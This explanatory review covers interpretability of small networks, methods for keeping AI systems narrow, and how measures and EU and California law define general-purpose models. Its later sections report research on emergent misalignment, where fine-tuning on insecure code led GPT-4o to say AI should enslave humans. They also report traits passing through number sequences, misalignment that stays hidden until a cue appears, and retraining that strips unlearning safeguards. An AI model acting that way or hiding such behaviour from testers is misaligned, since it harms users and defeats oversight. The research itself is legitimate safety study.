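| Experiment | Networks | Tasks | How researchers scored understanding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Transformers with at most tens of millions of nonzero weights | 20 two-way choices in Python code | Number of connections needed for the task | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary network of equal ability |
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent networks with a memory of 1 to 81 numbers | 62 exercises on lists of bits or whole numbers | Whether the extracted program solved the task with 100% accuracy | No program for 30 of the 62 tasks |
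| Gross and colleagues | 151 transformers with about 8,300 weights each | Finding the largest of four numbers | Accuracy that a proof could guarantee | Shorter proofs guaranteed much less than the true accuracy |

### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary network, nearly every part affects many others, so even a simple task such as recognising a quotation mark may involve a large share of the network. Gao and colleagues repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

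For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits in their sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, the model did the task badly, which is good evidence that the model had been using the circuit to do it.

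One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for the opening mark, one showing that it is a quotation mark and the other whether it is single or double. A later part uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second number determines the closing mark.

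Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or, if it lies inside another list, two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. In simplified terms, two opening brackets among 100 symbols give an average of 0.02, while one among ten gives 0.1, so a long nested list can seem less nested than a short flat one.

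Anyone who knows this mechanism can predict that the model will fail on long nested lists and when an earlier comment contains stray opening brackets. The researchers tested both cases, and the model failed as expected. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This reaches the second grade of understanding because the researchers predicted the failures from the mechanism, whereas KataGo's weaknesses were found only after an opponent had played a huge number of games.

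Gao and colleagues read only three of the 20 circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Understanding a circuit also leaves questions about the rest of the network. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses nine, so these parts may also do other work in different kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain the surviving weights one at a time. It reports success with a substantial fraction, far more than in an ordinary network. This approach could cover parts of a network for which nobody has written a task, but explaining each weight doesn't by itself explain what thousands of them do together.

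The extra computation makes the method impractical for the most advanced general models, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but it might be practical for narrow tools. By Aguirre's figures, a tool the size of AlphaFold would need only about a hundredth of GPT-4's computation even if its own computation increased 1,000-fold. The larger obstacle is that Gao and colleagues have trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also warn that more capable models may do complicated tasks in ways that have no simple description. Total size is not itself the problem, because when they made a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to read.

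### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI systems would extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary programs. Michaud and colleagues, a group that includes Tegmark, made a first attempt at automating this. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a small memory after each item. Their method has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that gets every test case right.
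2. Simplify its weights without reducing its accuracy.
3. Look at the values that the memory takes. If they form tight clusters, treat each cluster as a combination of bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce how the memory changes and what the network outputs, and put them into a Python program.

The memory of a network that had learned to add binary numbers formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. The program derived from the network adds from right to left and carries the one, as people do on paper. The researchers then wrote a machine-checked proof that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones that were not in the tests. This reaches the third grade, but the proof covers only the program, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

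The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of each task, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The researchers had dropped any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, which made the selection favourable to the method. Even so, the method recovered a program for checking whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, but not for the last four. It also failed on finding the largest number so far. The method tended to fail when noise blurred the clusters, or when the network stored a continuous quantity that formed no clusters.

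People also cannot always follow a correct program. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplifying step, the method turned it into a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, which have no visible purpose. With that step, it produced a program that remembers the last five numbers and adds them. The two programs give the same answers, so a score based on correct answers would count both as successes.

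### From a mechanism to a proof

Gross and colleagues inspected networks that were already about 99.92% accurate at finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that each network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 3, 7, 10 and 12, the 12 gets about 92% of the weight, and the network outputs 12. This explanation held for all 151 networks.

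They wanted to use this account to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than testing every input. Running all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs takes roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, but no insight. A proof that used part of the mechanism needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy on average. Proofs that relied on more of the mechanism needed only a few million, but the best of these guaranteed about 70%, and the worst guaranteed practically nothing.

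The guarantees are so far below the true accuracy because the account leaves out small effects that look like noise, and a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a journey has 20 stages, and each may run up to five minutes late or early. The traveller will usually arrive close to the expected time because the errors partly cancel, but anyone guaranteeing the arrival time must allow for a delay of 100 minutes. In a network with many layers, this allowance can grow until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues think there may often be no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour.

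Researchers can also use the method to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of its mechanism, and returns the accuracy that the explanation can guarantee. A faithful explanation should give a higher guarantee with less computation, so researchers would not have to judge explanations by how plausible they sound.

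The exact answer could be computed here because the task was narrow enough for a computer to run every possible input. This quickly becomes infeasible for larger tasks. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Proving a limit on KataGo's errors would therefore require knowledge of its mechanism, and so far researchers have found only a few suspicious channels in layer 26.

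## Experiments on making an AI system narrow and keeping it so

People have managed to interpret, or prove much about, only networks that do very small jobs. A useful tool has to do a bigger job and still be unable to do much else, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers can build one. In 2022 he argued that the methods an AI learns most easily for problems we want solved will also work on problems we don't want it to solve. In his example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because everything it learns about driving a red car also works for a blue one.

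He is right about cars. A developer could keep the system from starting when its camera detects blue paint, but anyone who removed that restriction could use it to drive blue cars, because the system would still have the ability to drive. The argument is weaker for tasks that have less in common, since a program trained only on chess can't drive. A developer therefore needs to know how much a useful task has in common with the dangerous ones, and researchers have begun to measure this.

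### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

The simplest way to make a narrow system is to train it on one task from the start. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested when this works, using a puzzle about odd and even numbers.

The network's input is a row of ones and zeros, some of which are switches and the rest data. Each switch stands for certain positions in the data, and the network has to determine whether the positions for the switches that are on hold an odd or an even number of ones. Suppose switch A stands for positions 1 and 3, switch B stands for positions 2 and 4, and the data are 1011. With only A on, there are two ones, so the answer is "even". With only B on, there is one, so the answer is "odd". With both on, there are three ones across all four positions, so the answer is "odd". The network isn't given the positions for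 each switch and has to learn them from examples labelled with the right answers.

A network that can already do tasks A and B separately has an easy way to do both at once, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd. Michaud and colleagues tested what happens when a network never sees the separate tasks. Their full version had four switches and 64 data positions. Each switch was assigned four positions, so the composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

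The puzzle is hard because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, since the missing position changes the answer half the time. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks don't search through these one at a time, but the difference may help explain why the simple tasks help so much. Networks with two hidden layers also learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, which would make sense if the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the results.

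If real skills build on each other in this way, a developer who wants a strong but narrow tool may have to teach it many things that the finished tool doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues warn that their puzzle is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that self-driving cars work without having been trained on a huge collection of text. In most real tasks, a nearly right answer is also worth something. A temperature forecast that is two degrees out is better than one that is five degrees out, so a network can improve gradually without first training on simpler tasks.

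### Specialists and general models in the same field

The same paper claims that the most capable AI system in any given field is now a general one. Mathematics fits this claim. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, a gold-medal score, from general-purpose language models that read the problems in ordinary English and worked within the contestants' time limits. Google DeepMind had given its model extra mathematical training, so its result doesn't show that general training alone was enough.

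AI systems specialized for mathematics are still useful. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it wrote its proofs in a language that a small program can check. Some users may value checkable proofs more than a slightly higher score.

General models have not overtaken specialist models at predicting protein structures or the weather, and neither field has needed a general model to make progress. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a possible drug binds to its target. Its developers report that it approaches the accuracy of detailed physical simulations with about a thousandth of the computation. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began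 running a machine-learning forecast alongside its physics-based one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

A likely reason for the difference is the kind of data each field uses. Mathematicians write down their reasoning, and language models train on huge amounts of writing. Forecasters need decades of pressure and temperature readings, which are mostly missing from a language model's training data. If this is right, specialist systems should last longest in fields that rely on measurements. But many of the jobs people want general AI to do, such as programming, legal work and office administration, are done in writing, and narrow tools will probably struggle to compete there, even setting aside Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools.

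Training on a broader range of data can also improve a specialized model without taking it outside its field. Microsoft's Aurora, described in *Nature* in 2025, first trained on many kinds of weather and climate data. Its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones, and it did better than existing systems at each. This resembles the parity puzzle, in which training on related tasks made a hard one learnable. Aurora is broad for a weather model, but none of its training involved persuading people or breaking into computers.

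### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

When the best system is a general one, developers might build it and then keep only the part they need. *Pruning* deletes pieces of a trained network. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate the answers of the large one (the teacher). Both methods require building the general system first, so they don't help people who don't want it built at all.

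Michaud and colleagues tried pruning on networks that had learned two separate composite tasks. They deleted the units that mattered least to one task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. In many networks the two skills were entangled. Even after the researchers had deleted as many units as they could without losing the first skill, a little training could recover some of the second. How entangled the skills were depended largely on the random numbers used to start training.

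Adding a penalty during further training on the first task gave a cleaner result. The penalty pushes the network to set all the weights of an unneeded unit to zero together, which concentrates the first skill in fewer units. This made it possible to delete more of the network, and the second skill didn't come back at any level of pruning. So developers can separate skills if they deliberately train for it, at least in a toy network.

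Pruning worked better than distillation in tests on more natural tasks. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the researchers wanted a small network that recognised even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network needed less data than distilling one or training from scratch, and it was the only method that worked consistently with fewer than 25 hidden units. The researchers then pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model predicted code much better than distilled models or models trained from scratch. However, the pruned model also benefited from Meta's original training, which the comparison doesn't count.

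The language-model experiment also produced a discouraging result. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If the model's knowledge of Python had been stored in one place, choosing carefully should have made a lasting difference. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so nobody knows how much narrower the models became.

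Michaud and colleagues think the difficulty of making a good specialist from a general model depends largely on what the general model's ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to move a few of them into a competent specialist. If it comes from one general method that the model applies to everything, there may be no separate Python skill, for example, to extract, and a specialist as good as the general model would be hard to make.

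Another risk of distillation is that a student may pick up more than the skill it is meant to learn. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a teacher that researchers had first trained to behave badly. They had it write sequences of numbers and discarded any that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences still behaved badly. The effect seems to occur only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones, so developers may be able to avoid it by starting the student from something else. But reading the numbers would not have revealed the problem, so an audit of the kind Drexler proposed would have missed it.

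### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used language models to test a version of Drexler's idea of limiting what a system knows. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they first removed documents connected with dangerous biology from the training text. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% to 9% of the training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

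The researchers measured the effect with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The usual alternative to filtering is *unlearning*, in which developers train a finished model until it appears to have lost some knowledge or ability. The leading unlearning methods did about as well as filtering when the researchers questioned the models, but filtering held up better when they tried to teach the knowledge back. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of retraining, and often sooner. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens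 (pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood.

Retraining can also undo unlearning by accident. When the researchers retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the unlearned models quickly regained the removed knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could remove the protection without noticing. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot control later training.

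Unlearning seems to leave the ability in the model, while filtering is closer to never having taught it. But filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Adding an unlearning method to a filtered model helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passage. They note that a person who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help. They also tried training models on false biology, which failed to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores.

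These experiments are evidence against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's claim, since the filtered models lost one body of knowledge but kept their general abilities. However, that knowledge consists largely of facts, which a model can't easily work out for itself. Persuasion and computer hacking depend more on skill with language and code, which a general assistant needs for its ordinary work, so a filter that removed enough text to prevent them might leave a model of little use. The models were also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing biology from what remained. Nobody has publicly tested such filtering on the most advanced models. A score on biology questions also doesn't show what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

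### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers usually make a specialised model by *fine-tuning* a general one, or training it further on examples of one task. They expect this to change mainly how the model performs that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the model's behaviour changed far beyond the task it was trained on.

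Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for something harmless. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning in this case harmful in ways that its developers and users didn't want. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

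The insecure code alone doesn't explain this behaviour. In one control experiment, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Neither that training nor training on secure code produced similar behaviour. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the examples. Unlike a teacher who shows students a flaw, someone who hides one from a beginner is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

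In another experiment, the training data consisted of number sequences instead of code or advice. The researchers produced it by telling a model to be evil and having it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o began to give misaligned answers, most often when the question's format was similar to that of the training data.

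The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original insecure-code study by Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on its eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. An overall rate can also hide which kinds of bad behaviour a model shows. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways.

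Small features of the data matter as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it more fragile than earlier papers had implied. Answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into bad behaviour and back. The effect is therefore real, but the percentage measured in one experiment is a poor guide to what the next will find.

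### Why the broad change comes more easily

A model trained only to write bad code can learn to behave badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues, in another 2026 paper, found that models learn the broad behaviour much more easily than the narrow one, judging by how efficient and stable each solution is. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of each training step changed over time, in the hope that one schedule would teach the advice with less harm elsewhere. No schedule reduced the harm by a meaningful amount. Betley and colleagues had also found no obvious point at which to stop training, because the model kept getting better at the narrow task while its broader behaviour got worse.

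One explanation is that the model already contains something like a character, which the new training strengthens. Language models learn from novels, films and arguments, so they must learn to predict what a villain would say. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models. By strengthening single patterns, they produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origins and repeatedly found stories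 about villains and domination.

If this is right, it is easier for training to make the whole model more villainous than to teach it a special rule that applies only to code. Nadaf tested whether a developer could produce the narrow behaviour without the broad one. He identified a structure in a model before any bad training and blocked it throughout that training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Yudkowsky would expect this, since the same machinery seems to produce both behaviours. However, the result comes from one model with 14 billion weights, and in Nadaf's tests the insecure code did no more harm than the code labelled as educational, which conflicts with the original finding.

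In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a general change of character is the main explanation. Before the bad training, they measured how similar 822 questions from real users were to the training data, based on each model's internal representations. After the training, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the questions that were more similar. The correlation between distance from the training data and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the results perfectly. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the answer to any single question is probably harder to predict. The program that scored the answers also agreed only moderately with human raters.

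The same researchers rewrote training examples in a different format without changing their content, such as turning medical advice into code. This cut misalignment by about half on average. They also compared the trained models with models they had only instructed to be evil, and found no consistent link between distance and harm in the instructed models. If bad training worked by switching on an evil character, the two groups should have looked more alike.

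Both accounts could be partly true, because training might strengthen a bad character mainly in situations that resemble the examples. Li and colleagues' account is more encouraging for developers of narrow tools, because it suggests that developers could estimate beforehand where a change will spread and concentrate their testing there.

These experiments mostly use data that researchers made bad on purpose, and they don't suggest that training a model on good translations will make it broadly misaligned. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that even harmless fine-tuning can somewhat weaken a model's safety training. The larger worry is that a specialist model's training data might contain a consistent kind of error that nobody noticed or that somebody planted. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training on human-written chemistry answers that readers had voted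 down, so the bad examples don't have to come from another AI.

Testing the finished specialist may not reveal misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way by default. All three could appear to work on standard tests, but when a prompt contained the right cue, the model behaved as badly as an untreated one. These cues can be hard to predict, so a tester can't try them all.

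How a developer makes a narrow AI system therefore affects what can go wrong with it. A weather model trained only on pressures and temperatures can't imitate a villain or give advice, but a coding assistant built from a general language model may be able to do both, even if its developers intend it only for code. This difference matters for how the law should treat specialised models derived from general ones.

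## How measurements and laws separate narrow from general systems

A coding assistant built from a general language model can count as narrow or general, depending on what we measure. Researchers have proposed several measures of generality, mostly to track progress towards human-level AI, and these give the most conflicting results for systems like this one.

### Counting tasks and grading their difficulty

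The obvious measure of generality is the number of kinds of task a system does well. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided systems into narrow and general, and classed protein-structure prediction as narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with a five-level scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to the two-way split. A system at their top level can do every cognitive task that humans do.

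Counting the tasks a system can do requires deciding what counts as one task, and there is no natural unit. A program that translates among 100 languages does one task, or 9,900 if we count each pair of languages once in each direction. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) nonetheless recommends measuring how widely and reliably a model performs across many tasks, because tests of abstract intelligence fail to predict how well language models do practical jobs such as summarising and coding. But how general a model looks on such a measure depends largely on which tasks are chosen.

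*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) suggests a way round this, using pocket calculators as an example. A calculator that can multiply only even numbers isn't general even at multiplication, but an ordinary calculator is, because it fails only when numbers have too many digits for it.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. Every task gets a difficulty *h*, and *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Then:

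capability *Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − *Ψ*²)

generality = 1/*S*

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. An all-round assistant solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so it is perfectly general. A specialist solves every task in half the subjects, however hard, and none in the other half. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

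The researchers tried the formula on puzzles in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to work out the missing letters in a series. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but missed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

On this measure, generality makes a system more predictable, which is a problem for supporters of narrow tools. If a perfectly general system solves a hard task, it will also solve every easier one. A specialized system can fail at an easy task, as KataGo did when it lost to a trick that beginners can learn to stop. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that developers might make safer systems by keeping them general but limiting their resources, so that they can't solve hard tasks. These limits could stop a system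 from designing a virus, which is hard, but they wouldn't stop it from deleting the wrong folder, which is easy.

The formula also needs a difficulty scale that works across subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could measure difficulty within each test, for example by the number of smells a rat had to remember, but nobody knows how to compare the difficulty of a chess position with that of a protein.

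### A common factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single statistical factor captures about half of the variation in models' scores across many tests. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories, not much below the 0.79 for tests in the same category. The correlations are partly a result of comparing old models with new ones, because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*.

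Epoch AI offers two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving the model for one job improves it for all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Narrow tools would be much easier to make in the contingent world, since developers could stop paying for the abilities they didn't want.

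There is a little evidence for the contingent world. After the common factor, the next pattern in the scores distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that skill in one area doesn't fully carry over to others.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the common factor over time. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. If this is right, models are becoming more specialised again even as they improve. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. Four models can easily produce a large common factor by chance, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

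A common factor describes a group of models, so it can't be used to determine whether one particular system is narrow. A chess program can't be run on most of these tests. The factor is useful for comparing general models with one another, but it is little help in drawing the line between narrow and general systems.

### Scores over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in ten equally weighted areas of ability, drawn from research on human intelligence. A system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

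An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines a series of averages, each penalising unevenness more severely than the last, into one score. On the same abilities, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Scores of this kind can be very sensitive to a single ability. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% of full marks would add three points to the ordinary average, but it would raise the geometric mean, one of the averages Fourati used, from zero to about 54%. Fourati avoids the zero by substituting a tiny positive number, so his result depends partly on the number he chose.

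Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Neither their total nor Fourati's works as a test of narrowness, because GPT-4 scored only 27% on the first and 7% on the second, yet people used it for law, programming and poetry.

### Counting human adjustments

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, ignores how many tasks a system can do and considers who changes it when its circumstances change. If a person has to retrain it, adjust its settings or rewrite its prompt, the system is narrow. If it makes the change itself, it is less narrow. He measures this with an index:

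*α* = (1 − *h*/*h*max) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the number of settings people must choose for each new task, *h*max is the number for a specialist tuned by hand, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system needs only 5 and performs 90% as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Most large language models count as narrow by this definition, because people adapt them to each job with prompts and further training. Unlike the other measures, the definition captures the fact that a system that can't change itself gives people an opportunity to check each change before it takes effect. Kriuk says that regulators in medicine and transport can put limits on the error rates of narrow systems, at least for familiar kinds of input, because the systems' behaviour is fixed. But someone who rewrites a prompt may not test the result, so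 the number of human adjustments is a poor guide to the number of checks. Kriuk's book proposes a way of thinking and reports no experiments.

His definition is closer to autonomy in Aguirre's scheme than to breadth. A program that solves one family of equations and picks all its own settings would score well on the index, even though it does only one job.

### Four systems compared

Nobody has run all of these tests on the four systems below, so most of the entries follow from the definitions.

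| Measure | Chess program | AlphaFold | Coding model made from a language model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | One | One | One as sold, perhaps many in fact | Many |
| Evenness across difficulty | Low on a mixed set of tasks | Low on a mixed set of tasks | Depends on how much non-coding work is in the test | Uneven, with some easy failures |
| Common factor | No score on most tests | No score on most tests | Probably high | High |
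| Ten human abilities | Close to 0% | Close to 0% | Well above 0% | 57% if built on GPT-5 without its tools |
| Human adjustment | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Mostly narrow, less so if it adapts itself |

The chess program and AlphaFold look narrow on nearly every row, although the chess program might look very general on a test of only chess positions. The coding model is harder to classify because its job is narrow, but its tested abilities may be almost as general as those of the model it came from. Kriuk's measure puts even the general agent mostly on the narrow side, so a regulator who relied on it would leave out the systems that worry people most.

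### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly based their rules on the amount of computation used in training, which developers can estimate before anyone has tested the model. The European Union's AI Act does begin with breadth. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a practical test, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises it. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

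- its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations;
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission says 10^23 operations is typical for training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces. The Commission's earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports, so the final version covers fewer models.

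The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that transcribes speech produces text, but it is not general-purpose even if its training passed the threshold, according to the Freshfields guide *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that weather models are also excluded. A smaller model can still count if it is general enough. "Significant generality" remains undefined, so people must rely mostly on the numerical test in ordinary cases and use their judgment in the rest.

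AlphaFold would fall well short of counting as a general-purpose model. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and by Aguirre's comparison AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of that, or about 1/500 of the 10^23 threshold. It also doesn't produce the kind of output that a general-purpose model must. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission set August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

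California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It applies to *frontier models*, which are *foundation models* trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, a state department must review these definitions every year.

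A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1/64 of the computation.

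A treaty that bans most advanced training has to define what it still allows. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) published a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. An international technical body could make exceptions for fields it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But the name of a field is a weak test of narrowness, since a general language model with extra medical training could also pass as medical technology.

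### A specialist made from a general model

The *International AI Safety Report* still counts a model as general-purpose after someone has adapted it mainly to one task. Betley and colleagues' results support this. Training GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its answers on other subjects, which could hardly have happened if the training had affected only its coding.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the new training uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model the size of GPT-4, that is nearly 7 × 10^24 operations. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning would have fallen far below that threshold. The rule is a sensible way to divide up paperwork, because a clinic that adapts a model to its own records can't document how another company trained it. The original developer keeps its duties,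 and the Act has separate rules for sensitive uses such as hiring. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed.

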